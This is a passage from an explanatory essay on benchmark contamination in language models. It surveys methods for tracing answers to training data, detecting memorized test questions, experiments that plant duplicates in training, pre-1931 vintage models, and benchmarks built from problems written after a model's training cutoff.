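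A search can also start from the model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that highlights the passages in an Olmo model's answer that occur word for word in its training data. The largest model's training data contains 4.6 trillion *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model processes. To avoid reading through all of them each time, the tool uses an index called infini-gram, which lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. The tool can then look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary, by comparing it with the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain it, and repeating. About 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion entries. If the complete phrase isn't in the data, the longest match for its opening is in one of the two entries next to where the phrase would be. Tracing a typical answer takes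 about four and a half seconds.

In one example, Olmo correctly solved a counting problem from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school math contest. OLMoTrace found one step of the solution word for word in the later training data, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. That calculation appears in many exercises, so the match supports only the ingredients version of the objection, though a critic could present it as the source of the answer. Liu and colleagues warn against reading a match as a cause of the output.

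The tool also misses lightly edited sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code snippets with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on those longer than 15 it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did. Each new name interrupts the match, and the short fragments between the names occur in many files.

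Researchers can't tell from a search alone whether a duplicate caused a right answer. They have to compare models trained with and without the duplicate, as Spiesberger and colleagues did for MuSR.

### Testing models whose data is secret

If a company doesn't release its training data, outsiders have to look for evidence in the model's behavior. Most of the tests use the probabilities that the model assigns to text, so they work only if the company lets outsiders see those probabilities.

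*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of a benchmark's questions to test whether a model trained on them. Benchmarks circulate as files, usually with the questions in an arbitrary order. A model that trained on the file may have learned that order too, but a model that didn't should, on average, assign it no higher probability than any other order.

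The tester joins the questions into one long text in the published order and computes the probability the model assigns to it, then does the same for many random orders. Suppose there are 99 random orders. If the model never trained on the file, the published order is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks in probability, so a tester who reports contamination only when it ranks first has a 1% risk of a false alarm. In general, the p-value is (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1), where *m* is the number of random orders and *k* is the number of them with a higher probability than the published order.

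Very small p-values would take an enormous number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also have a version that needs less computation. They cut the file into blocks, shuffle only within each block, and test whether the published order is more probable than the average shuffled one across all the blocks.

The guarantee against false alarms doesn't depend on how the model works, but it holds only if the order of the questions is arbitrary. If the questions are sorted by topic or difficulty, a model may assign that order a higher probability without ever having trained on the file. The guarantee also applies to one test at a time. Someone who runs a hundred tests on clean models with a 5% threshold should expect about five false alarms.

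The guarantee doesn't cover how often the test detects real contamination. To measure this, Oren and colleagues trained a small model on about 20 billion tokens of text in which they had planted ten test sets, each between 1 and 100 times. The test detected every set planted at least ten times. In slides for a talk, they put the detection rate at about half for sets with two to four copies, and call detection at low copy counts a major open problem. They also checked four public models and found evidence of contamination in only one case, Mistral on the science benchmark ARC-Easy. The negative results make it unlikely that the models were trained on many copies of the test files, but they don't rule out a few copies, a file in a different order, or reworded questions.

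#### Finishing the question

A more direct method is to give the model the beginning of a test question and see whether it produces the rest. The end of a question seldom follows from its beginning, so a model that regularly reproduces the end word for word has almost certainly trained on the text.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used this method to explain an odd result. Other researchers had raised the math scores of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, by reinforcement learning with random rewards, which should teach a model nothing. The same training did little or nothing for Meta's Llama 3.1. Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5 had already memorized the test, so they gave both models the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a popular set of 500 competition problems.

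Given the first three-fifths of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, and Llama 3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the questions. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", supplied the rest of the question, whether 2<sup>24</sup> is a perfect *n*th power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama continued with a different question.

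The control tests make the result convincing. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions and answered 2% of them. It completed 20% of the questions from the 2024 AIME and none from the 2025 AIME. It also completed almost none of the questions in Minerva Math, although that benchmark had been public since 2022, so models don't memorize every old benchmark.

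The exact-copy version of the objection is true for Qwen2.5 and MATH-500, but that doesn't mean the model can't do mathematics. Wu and colleagues think Qwen2.5 is better at mathematics than Llama, based on how the two models learned from freshly generated arithmetic problems.

Failure to complete the questions is much weaker evidence that they were absent from the training data. A model may have stored a solution without being able to recite the question, or its developer may have trained it not to recite text. Successful completions can also mislead, because some endings are easy to guess. Given the first 80% of each MATH-500 question, Llama completed 17.8% of them, though some of those may have been in its training data too. A completion rate therefore means little unless it is compared with another model's rate or with the same model's rate on a newer benchmark.

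#### Faint signals and added context

*Membership inference* is a way of estimating whether a particular text was in the training data from the probability the model gives it. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they trained on. But a plain sentence gets a high probability whether or not the model trained on it, and developers usually run a model through its pretraining data only once, so a single question among trillions of words has very little effect. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, add that this effect gets weaker as models grow. For a single question, the method often does little better than chance.

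*Dataset inference* tries to overcome this by adding up the faint signals from a thousand or more questions. The tester compares them with the signals from questions of the same kind that the model certainly didn't train on. If the signals are stronger overall for the suspect questions, the tester concludes that those questions were in the training data. The two sets must be alike in every other respect, however, because the model will assign higher probabilities to a set that is merely easier or more plainly worded.

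*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) describes CoDeC, a method from NVIDIA that needs no second set. CoDeC puts one question from a benchmark in front of another and measures how the second one's probability changes. If the benchmark is new to the model, the probability usually rises, because the extra question shows the format and vocabulary. A model that trained on the benchmark gains little from the extra question, which may also interfere with what it memorized. The CoDeC score is the share of questions whose probability falls.

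In the NVIDIA experiments, this score was higher for a randomly chosen training dataset than for a randomly chosen unseen one 99.9% of the time, compared with 76% to 90% for three older measures. But Zawalski and colleagues caution that a high score does not prove a dataset was in the training data, because training on similar material raises the score too. When they fine-tuned a model on some questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score also became high for MMLU questions they had left out.

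### How often the tests are right

Zarzecki and colleagues tried CoDeC and two forms of dataset inference on 25 models for which they knew whether a given dataset had been in the training data. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, the third method in the table, uses a language model to write the comparison set when no suitable unseen questions exist. These are the total results for each method, with inconclusive answers counted as wrong.

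| Method | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 | 73% |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | 49% |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 | 53% |
| All | 201 of 335 | 60% |

Even 60% overstates how well the methods work, because in many of these cases the right answer was "no". One part of the audit used three sizes of OLMo 2, an earlier open-data model, and six sets of questions. The models had trained on only one of the six, the practice questions that come with GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems. Always answering "no" would have been right 15 times out of 18. LLM Dataset Inference was right 12 times and CoDeC 9 times.

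LLM Dataset Inference failed here because a benchmark's practice and test questions sometimes differ in difficulty or style. It gave 28 correct answers out of 32 on slices of a large text collection where the seen and unseen halves were alike. The post-hoc method had too little text to work with. A model that learns to write from 2,000 samples produces questions that are easy to tell from real ones, and this difference hid any sign of memorization. When the comparison texts came from a model trained on nearly the whole collection, the method's correct answers rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.

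CoDeC gave nearly the same scores to the seen and unseen halves of a dataset. Zawalski and colleagues count training on similar data as contamination, so by their definition this is not really an error. Their near-perfect result came from an easier comparison, between large training collections and unrelated newer datasets. But a developer may openly train on a benchmark's practice questions, which are meant for that purpose. CoDeC can't distinguish this from training on the test questions as well, so it can't show whether the test questions leaked.

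Zarzecki and colleagues also ran CoDeC and LLM Dataset Inference on models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. Google's Gemma 3 was the only family that LLM Dataset Inference did not flag for the GSM8K practice questions, and its CoDeC scores were lower than the others'. The researchers infer that Google probably didn't train Gemma 3 on those questions. The inference is reasonable, but nobody outside Google can check it. LLM Dataset Inference had also wrongly flagged OLMo 2 on two other benchmarks, and outsiders could correct that mistake only because OLMo 2's developers had published its training data.

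## Training models with and without the answers

The most direct way to learn whether a duplicate caused a right answer is to train the same model twice on the same data, leaving the suspect texts out of one run. If the model trained without those texts solves the bath problem as often as the other, the copies made no difference, even if there were many of them.

This comparison is rarely affordable for the largest models. Pretraining takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of tokens. Spiesberger and colleagues note that some runs for Meta's Llama 4 used 30 trillion tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on that much text would take about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a second run would take as many again. OpenAI judged retraining too expensive even for GPT-3,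 which took much less computation to train.

Besides being expensive, this experiment requires a developer to find duplicates before leaving them out, and string filters miss nearly all semantic duplicates. Two training runs also differ by chance, so a small gap between their results means little unless someone repeats the experiment.

Researchers therefore usually take a model that is cheap to train, add known duplicates of test questions to its training data, and see what changes. This shows how duplicates can affect a model of that size, but not how they affected GPT-4.

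### Adding duplicates to an existing model

Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half at random, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. They used *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training only a small set of added parameters. Each experiment took two to three hours on eight graphics processors. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, wrote the worked solutions that Olmo 3 trained on.

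They also tested on a related benchmark each time, to see how far any gain spread. They paired the MuSR murder mysteries with TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles; the ZebraLogic logic puzzles with ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's ARC; and the MBPP Python exercises with HumanEval, another set of Python exercises.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuned on | Half with duplicates | Other half | Related benchmark |
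|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Nothing | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | Nothing | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
| MBPP | Nothing | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
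| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

The equal gains on both halves of MuSR fit the same-task version of the objection, but stored answers can't explain them. The result was the same with exact duplicates and with three kinds of semantic duplicate, each less like the original than the last.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from the duplicates themselves. Unlike the untouched Olmo 3, the fine-tuned model had also been trained on Claude's reasoning about this type of mystery, and a better teacher model produced larger gains. The texts that resembled MuSR without duplicating it are only a partial control, because none of them were MuSR-like problems.

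Spiesberger and colleagues call the overall pattern *shallow generalization*, since the gains reached new questions in the same benchmark but mostly not the related one. Testing that description requires a related benchmark on which the model could have improved. Olmo 3 got 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gets about 24%, so the puzzles may have been too hard for any improvement to show. ARC-Challenge doesn't test logic puzzles. HumanEval is the only one of the three that is both similar to the benchmark used in training and easy enough for the model to show improvement, and its score rose from 55.3% to 67.0% after training on semantic duplicates of MBPP. The rise is a little over twice its standard error if the two scores are independent, so it could still be luck, but it comes from the best of the three controls and suggests that the generalization was not shallow. Spiesberger and colleagues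 acknowledge that their controls are imperfect, and recommend that others choose one where the model scores well above chance.

The results on ZebraLogic were different again. Exact duplicates helped, but semantic duplicates had almost no effect, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy on both halves by more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that shuffling the clues, swapping the subject matter and rewording the text all at once made the training puzzles too different from the real ones. The earlier leak also affected their results, because many puzzles in the "other half" had already been in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data.

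On ZebraLogic, fine-tuning on the most similar texts in Olmo 3's own data, mostly much easier puzzles, cut the score from 36.9% to 22.9%. Fine-tuning can evidently lower a score by itself, so the right baseline for all such experiments is a second model that has had the same amount of fine-tuning on clean data, not an untouched model.

### A realistic dose

Spiesberger and colleagues also ran that comparison, using a proportion of duplicates meant to match real training data. In their search for duplicates of MBPP questions, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were real duplicates. Multiplying these percentages gives 4 duplicates of any given test question per 10,000 training examples.

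The researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 clean fine-tuning examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR mysteries. A second version of the data had 500 exact duplicates instead, and a third stayed clean. They trained three base models on each version for ten passes through the data. The table shows the score of the model trained with semantic duplicates minus the score of the model trained on clean data, in percentage points.

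| Base model | Mysteries with duplicates | Other mysteries |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

All six differences are statistically significant, but the one for Olmo 3 on the other mysteries is the weakest. It is only narrowly significant (p = 0.037), there was no gap halfway through training, and part of the final gap appeared because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The two Qwen results don't have this problem, since their clean models improved during training. Nobody outside Alibaba knows what the Qwen models were trained on before these runs, but any earlier exposure would affect the clean and contaminated runs alike.

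The experiment is good evidence that a small share of duplicates can raise scores on questions that have none. But "natural rate" is an overstatement, because the rate comes from MBPP's very standard exercises, and MuSR had no known duplicates. Because all 125 mysteries had duplicates in the same training run, 5% of the training examples came from a single benchmark. That share may be realistic for a popular coding test but not for an obscure one.

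Spiesberger and colleagues warn that their work "could easily be misread as 'debunking' LLM capabilities". In their view, contamination makes the gains hard to interpret, and part of a gain may be shallow, but it does not make the gains illusory. The MuSR result supports this view. A model that solves new MuSR mysteries can solve MuSR mysteries, but it would be a mistake to assume it has become better at detective work in general. They also raise the objection to their own project that developers may not care about unfamiliar tasks if they can train on all the common ones.

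### Training small models from scratch

When a study fine-tunes an existing model, it may be unclear what that model was trained on earlier. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* by pretraining dozens of models themselves. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, so the largest took less than a millionth of the computation in the example above. The researchers trained each model on ordinary web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, the benchmark of 5,000 competition problems that includes MATH-500.

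Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test scored about as badly as models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, scores rose almost to the maximum. Schaeffer and colleagues then reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers. Every model they report on scored 0.04% or less on the changed problems, however many copies it had trained on. This is a pure case of the exact-copy version of the objection, because the near-perfect scores depended on the exact text of the problems.

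A single copy still left a trace in the *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each correct next token. For each number of copies, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve

*L* = *E* + *C*<sub>0</sub> · *C*<sup>−*α*</sup>

in which *L* is the loss on the MATH test set and *C* is the computation spent on training. As *C* grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so *E* is the lowest loss that any amount of training could reach. Without copies, *E* was 3.594. Almost every model that had trained on even one copy was already below that, so by this calculation one copy was worth more than infinite computation.

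That conclusion is less alarming than it sounds. A loss of 3.594 means that the correct token typically gets a probability of about 1 in 36. Enough clean training would very likely do better than that on text full of standard mathematical notation, so the curve, which was fitted to five small model sizes, probably fails for larger models. One copy also didn't produce more right answers. Still, the result suggests that tests based on probabilities can detect contamination too slight to have changed the score.

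#### How fresh text dilutes the copies

Larger models gained more from a given number of copies of the test set. But larger models also train on more text, which weakens the effect of the copies. The 344-million-parameter model trained on about 7 billion tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of its data. In 30 trillion tokens, the same 100 copies would make up about one part in 200,000.

To see whether the test set's share of the training data matters, Schaeffer and colleagues kept the number of copies fixed and trained on up to 16 times as much text, all of it new. Models with few or no copies got better at predicting the test set, as expected, but models with many copies got worse. The extra text began to hurt at 32 copies for the smallest model and at only 1 for a model with 93 million parameters, so the larger model more easily lost the advantage it had gained from the copies.

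Bordt and colleagues reported the same effect earlier for multiple-choice benchmarks in *How much can we forget about data contamination?* (2025). According to Schaeffer and colleagues, that work reached models of 1.6 billion parameters by planting different parts of the test sets in the same run, with a different number of copies for each part. This design takes less compute than a separate run for each number of copies, but gives messier results. Together, the two experiments make it unlikely that a few stray copies in an enormous pretraining corpus explain a high score. They are less reassuring about copies that enter late in training, as ZebraLogic's did, because little new text follows to dilute them.

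Later training can also hide contamination. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the practice problems that come with MATH, test loss fell for models trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set and rose for models trained on more. But on problems with changed numbers, fine-tuning reduced the loss in 14 of 17 cases. The contaminated models were learning some mathematics while forgetting the stored solutions, and the forgetting affected test loss more. A drop in score after fine-tuning may therefore reflect a loss of recall rather than a loss of ability.

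#### Why recitation breaks

A model that recites a solution has to get every token right. If it has a 99% chance of continuing correctly at each step, it will reproduce a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token one 2% of the time. A model that works out the answer can word its solution in many ways, so one unexpected word matters less.

The *temperature* setting controls how often a model departs from its most probable next token. At 0 the model always picks that token, and at 1 it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues call high temperature a "truth serum". Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with ten copies or fewer, but divided those of heavily contaminated models by as much as 40.

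The test probably doesn't catch every recited solution. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a model's loss usually falls as it recites, following *E* + *A*·*t*<sup>−*α*</sup> at the *t*-th token. The chance of finishing depends on the sum of these losses. If *E* is above zero, every token adds a fixed risk, and the chance of finishing a long solution soon becomes tiny. If *E* is close to zero and *α* is 1 or less, the risks shrink but their sum still grows without limit. If *E* is still close to zero but *α* is greater than 1, the sum levels off, and the model has a fair chance of reciting a solution of any length. A tester could therefore miss the most heavily repeated solutions, which matter most.

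### Memorizing and learning at the same time

Training on copies didn't help Schaeffer's models once the problems were reworded, but training on duplicates helped Olmo 3 solve new mysteries. The most likely reason for the difference is model size. A model with 344 million parameters has almost no ability in competition mathematics, so it can only recite answers. Olmo 3 could already solve two-thirds of the mysteries, so training could improve an ability it already had. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that recall and reasoning would interact in larger models in ways their experiments can't show.

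Xie and colleagues had already seen both effects in one model in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024). They used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which from what the islanders say. After fine-tuning, models solved the training puzzles almost perfectly but did markedly worse on slightly changed versions, a clear sign of memorizing. During the same training, they also got better at puzzles they had never seen.

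### Estimating a text's influence without retraining

Researchers can use an *influence function* instead of training a second model without a given text, which takes less computation. Each text slightly changes the model's parameters during training, and the function estimates whether that change made a particular answer more probable, and by how much. The method is approximate and applies to small changes.

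*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) applied the method to two Cohere models and a sample of five million pretraining documents. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they differed from question to question. For simple mathematical questions, such as finding the slope of a line, the most influential documents rarely contained the answer. They often showed how to do the calculation, for instance as a formula or a piece of code, and the same documents tended to help with many questions of one type.

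This is evidence against the exact-copy version of the objection for those questions, and it is consistent with the models having learned a method, as a student does from a textbook. But it doesn't rule out the next two versions. A page that works out the slope of a different line is a near-duplicate of the question. Separating the versions would require testing the models on problems whose solutions combine several procedures that no single document puts together.

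### Models from before the answers existed

A developer can train a language model only on text written before a certain date, instead of removing particular duplicates. Such a model is called a *vintage model*. If all of its training text is older than electronic computers, nobody has to search it for duplicates of a Python exercise.

The largest such model so far is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Its developers also trained a "modern twin", a model of the same design, on web text using the same amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests on average, most clearly on tests of knowledge. Leaving out questions that would make no sense to someone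 in 1930 roughly halved that gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language and number tasks.

Levine and colleagues tested whether a model that has never read about computers can learn to program. They showed vintage models and modern counterparts a few Python functions as examples, gave them HumanEval problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts was right. This scoring is generous, since a model with a 1% chance per attempt would solve 63% of such problems. The vintage models still did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with size. Their correct solutions were all either one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to one of the examples.

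In the best case, the problem included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and asked for one that decodes it. The model copied the function and changed a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this "suggests an understanding of inverse functions." It might, but a model that copies an example and changes one character at random will also occasionally get the right answer in 100 attempts. It would help to know how often the model made this change rather than another.

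More practice in programming narrowed the gap. ricdomolm, in *talkie-1930-coder*, reports that a version of talkie fine-tuned on 100,000 step-by-step records of software repairs fixed 4.5% of 446 real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. A companion model pretrained on web text and fine-tuned the same way fixed 5.75%, or about 26 bugs to talkie's 20. In five repeated runs, talkie's count ranged from 16 to 23. So a model can learn a little programming without any in its pretraining, and pretraining on the web gave surprisingly little advantage. However, both scores are very low, which leaves little room for a difference. Olmedo (2025), in *mini-coder*, reports that a modern model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 18.6% on the benchmark after training on 400,000 such records. The 100,000 records are also practice at the same task, so the result can't rule out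 the same-task version of the objection.

#### Leaks from the future

It is hard to keep contamination out of vintage models, although Levine and colleagues describe them as free of it by construction. When asked who was president in 1936, a version of their own model, talkie, answered Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

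Modern facts get into the training data through wrongly dated documents and through introductions and footnotes that later editors added to old books. The most accurate programs for turning scanned pages into text also sometimes add modern facts that aren't on the page. Later training can bring in modern material too. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and after this training an early version was "speaking in listicles".

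Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, worked harder to prevent leakage of later text into the training data. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from the text. They also required nearly every word of each answer in the instruction-following training examples to come from a passage in an old document. They still say that removing all leakage is difficult.

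How much a leak matters depends on what is being tested. A few leaked pages about the United Nations won't teach a model Python, but one page from a modern physics textbook might spoil a test of whether it can discover relativity.

#### Why failure proves little

In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, Robin Sloan (2026) points out that a smart person from the 1930s could easily learn Python, and concludes from talkie's results that a language model from the 1930s can't really do so. That is true of talkie, but its results are weak evidence about language models in general, because talkie is small and small models fail at many things whatever their training data contains. Luo and colleagues compared several vintage and modern models on three multiple-choice benchmarks where guessing scores about 25%.

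| Model | Newest text | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

The questions favor models trained on modern English, but the gap is still meaningful. talkie performs at about the level of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth of its parameters. Bad scans explain part of this. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Some automatic cleaning raises that to 70%.

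Passing a hard test is much stronger evidence for the ability than failing is against it, as the likelihood ratios show. Suppose that if language models can in principle go well beyond their training data, one of talkie's size would do so on a hard test only 2% of the time, and that if they can't, a leak or luck would still produce a pass 0.1% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds in favor of the ability by 20, while a failure multiplies them by 0.98/0.999, or about 0.98, which barely changes them. These numbers are invented, and a pass would be weaker evidence if leaks were more likely, but the asymmetry holds for any model that would probably fail either way.

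A failure by a stronger vintage model would be more informative. In April, Levine and colleagues were training one at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it in the summer. Other projects are smaller. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and also lists Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. The supply of old text will soon limit how strong these models can get. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens, which is enough for a model like the original ChatGPT but a small fraction of what Llama 4 used.

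### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be very strong evidence against the first four versions of the objection, because the training text couldn't contain the theory, and practice on routine problems doesn't prepare anyone to replace Newton's account of gravity. Only the ingredients version would still apply, and it would apply to Einstein too.

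A proposed procedure, the Einstein Test, would make the question precise. Developers first submit their system's design and training method. A committee then picks a historical breakthrough, without telling the developers in advance, and assembles the knowledge available before it. The system may ask for experiments, and experts supply the results if people at the time could have obtained them. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

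Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis was an early attempt to train a model without the answers. Its small model, GPT-1900, was trained on text from before 1900, then on physics texts, and then by reinforcement learning on discovery problems. Hla's model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* notes that the standard version includes some later data and presents a filtered alternative. Another, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, lists physics texts from before 1905 in the training data. Those could include Lorentz's 1904 paper, which already has many of the equations of special relativity, so if that version produced the equations, it might not have discovered them. Failure would also be weak evidence that language models can't make such discoveries, because GPT-1900 does no better than guessing on ARC-Challenge.

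It would be far cheaper to give a strong modern model the historical evidence with the names disguised than to train a model without the answers. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. An open model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence in each of five episodes, three historical and two invented. It was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% without them, when guessing would score 50%. Even with the names disguised, it always recognized relativity, because the algebra identifies the theory whatever the symbols are called. Accuracy fell most on the two invented episodes, from 83% to 25%, so lost memories of history books can't explain the whole drop, and the names themselves must have held clues. Disguising the names removes some useful information and leaves some memories intact, and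 it is hard to tell which has happened.

The people who set the test know which experiments turned out to matter, and by mentioning them they can unintentionally lead a system most of the way to the answer. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that such indirect contamination remains possible even with a strict cutoff. It ranks any rediscovery below a result on a question that is still open, where the testers have no known answer to give away.

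## Problems written after a model was trained

Testers can give an ordinary model problems written after its training cutoff, then compare its scores on these and on older problems of the same kind. A model that relied on stored copies should do much worse on the new problems. Testers get much of the protection that a vintage model offers, without having to train a model.

### From twenty problems to nine thousand

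Horace He made this comparison famous in March 2023, when he found that GPT-4 solved all ten of the easy old Codeforces problems he tried and none of the ten recent ones. The sample was tiny, but luck is not a plausible explanation. If a problem's age made no difference, the chance that the ten GPT-4 solved would all be old was 1 in 184,756. It was less clear whether the recent problems were as easy as the old ones.

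Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) addressed that doubt in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*. They collected 8,116 Codeforces problems and about 840 from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles, and counted how often each problem's name appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If GPT-4 relied on stored copies, it should do better on widely copied problems from before its September 2021 training cutoff. For later problems, the number of copies should make no difference, because those copies appeared after the cutoff.

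The Codeforces results fit this prediction. For old problems of equal difficulty, each one-unit increase in the log of the number of mentions was associated with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test case. For new problems the figure was 0.0%, with a 95% interval from −1.4% to 1.4%. New problems may well be harder, but that wouldn't explain why the number of mentions stopped mattering. The effect on old problems is modest, though, and GPT-4 was doing more than reproducing memorized solutions, since it passed more test cases on easy new problems than on hard new ones.

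GPT-4 had to give numerical answers to Project Euler puzzles without running a program. It got some old puzzles right but none of the new ones. The recommended way to solve them is to write a program, so its correct answers probably came from memory.

These results are out of date. In 2025, the best model tested in *LiveCodeBench Pro* solved 53% of medium-difficulty problems from recent contests without external tools, but none of the hard ones. The medium problems were harder than the ones GPT-4 failed. Current models routinely solve new easy problems and do well on far harder ones in live contests.

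### Benchmarks that keep changing

A set of new problems stays new only until developers train the next models, so some benchmarks add problems continually. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 programming problems from contests, nearly all on the websites LeetCode and AtCoder, and dated each by the day of its contest. A tester can then score a model only on problems dated after its training cutoff, or after its release if the developer gives no cutoff.

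Some models' scores dropped sharply on newer problems. The 33-billion-parameter base model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. Codestral, from the French company Mistral, solved 36.5% of problems from before February 2024 and 28.3% of later ones. GPT-4o also did worse on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onward, after its training cutoff.

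Jain and colleagues found no comparable drop for GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro or the Claude 3 models, so LeetCode had probably not become much harder. All the models' scores stayed fairly level on AtCoder problems. The most likely explanation for the drop is that some developers' training data included old LeetCode contests.

LiveCodeBench has since become too easy. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.52% in September 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models. Many of the problems are also old enough for recent models to have trained on them, so a score on the whole set no longer measures performance on unseen problems.

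*LiveBench* (2024) describes a broader benchmark, with questions from recent math competitions, scientific papers and datasets. Its organizers replace about a sixth of the questions each month, according to *Position* (2026), so the whole set turns over in about six months. Even so, if a model's cutoff is three months before the test, about half of the questions are older than the cutoff. The organizers also make the questions harder over time, so a lower score in a later month isn't by itself evidence of contamination.

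#### Fresh software bugs

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automates the collection of new tasks by searching GitHub for reports of software problems that programmers have since fixed. The model gets the report and the faulty code, and succeeds if its repair passes the tests that came with the real fix. The leaderboard flags results that include tasks whose reports predate the model's release. Using the release date is safer than using the model's stated training cutoff.

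GPT-4.1 scored 31.1% on the tasks from January 2025 and 26.7% on those from March and April. Of the other twelve entries, nine scored higher on the later tasks, by up to 3.7 points, and three scored lower, by at most 1.5. One larger drop among thirteen entries is weak evidence of contamination, and many of the later tasks also predate GPT-4.1's release in mid-April.

The gaps between these fresh tasks and SWE-bench Verified, the fixed benchmark of software bugs, were larger. DeepSeek's March 2025 model solved 39.7% of the fixed set and 21.3% of the March and April tasks. Some of that difference arises because people checked the Verified tasks by hand, while automatic collection lets in some unclear or unsolvable ones. But OpenAI, itself a model developer, also suspects contamination. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that gains on the fixed set increasingly reflect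 how much of it a model saw in training.

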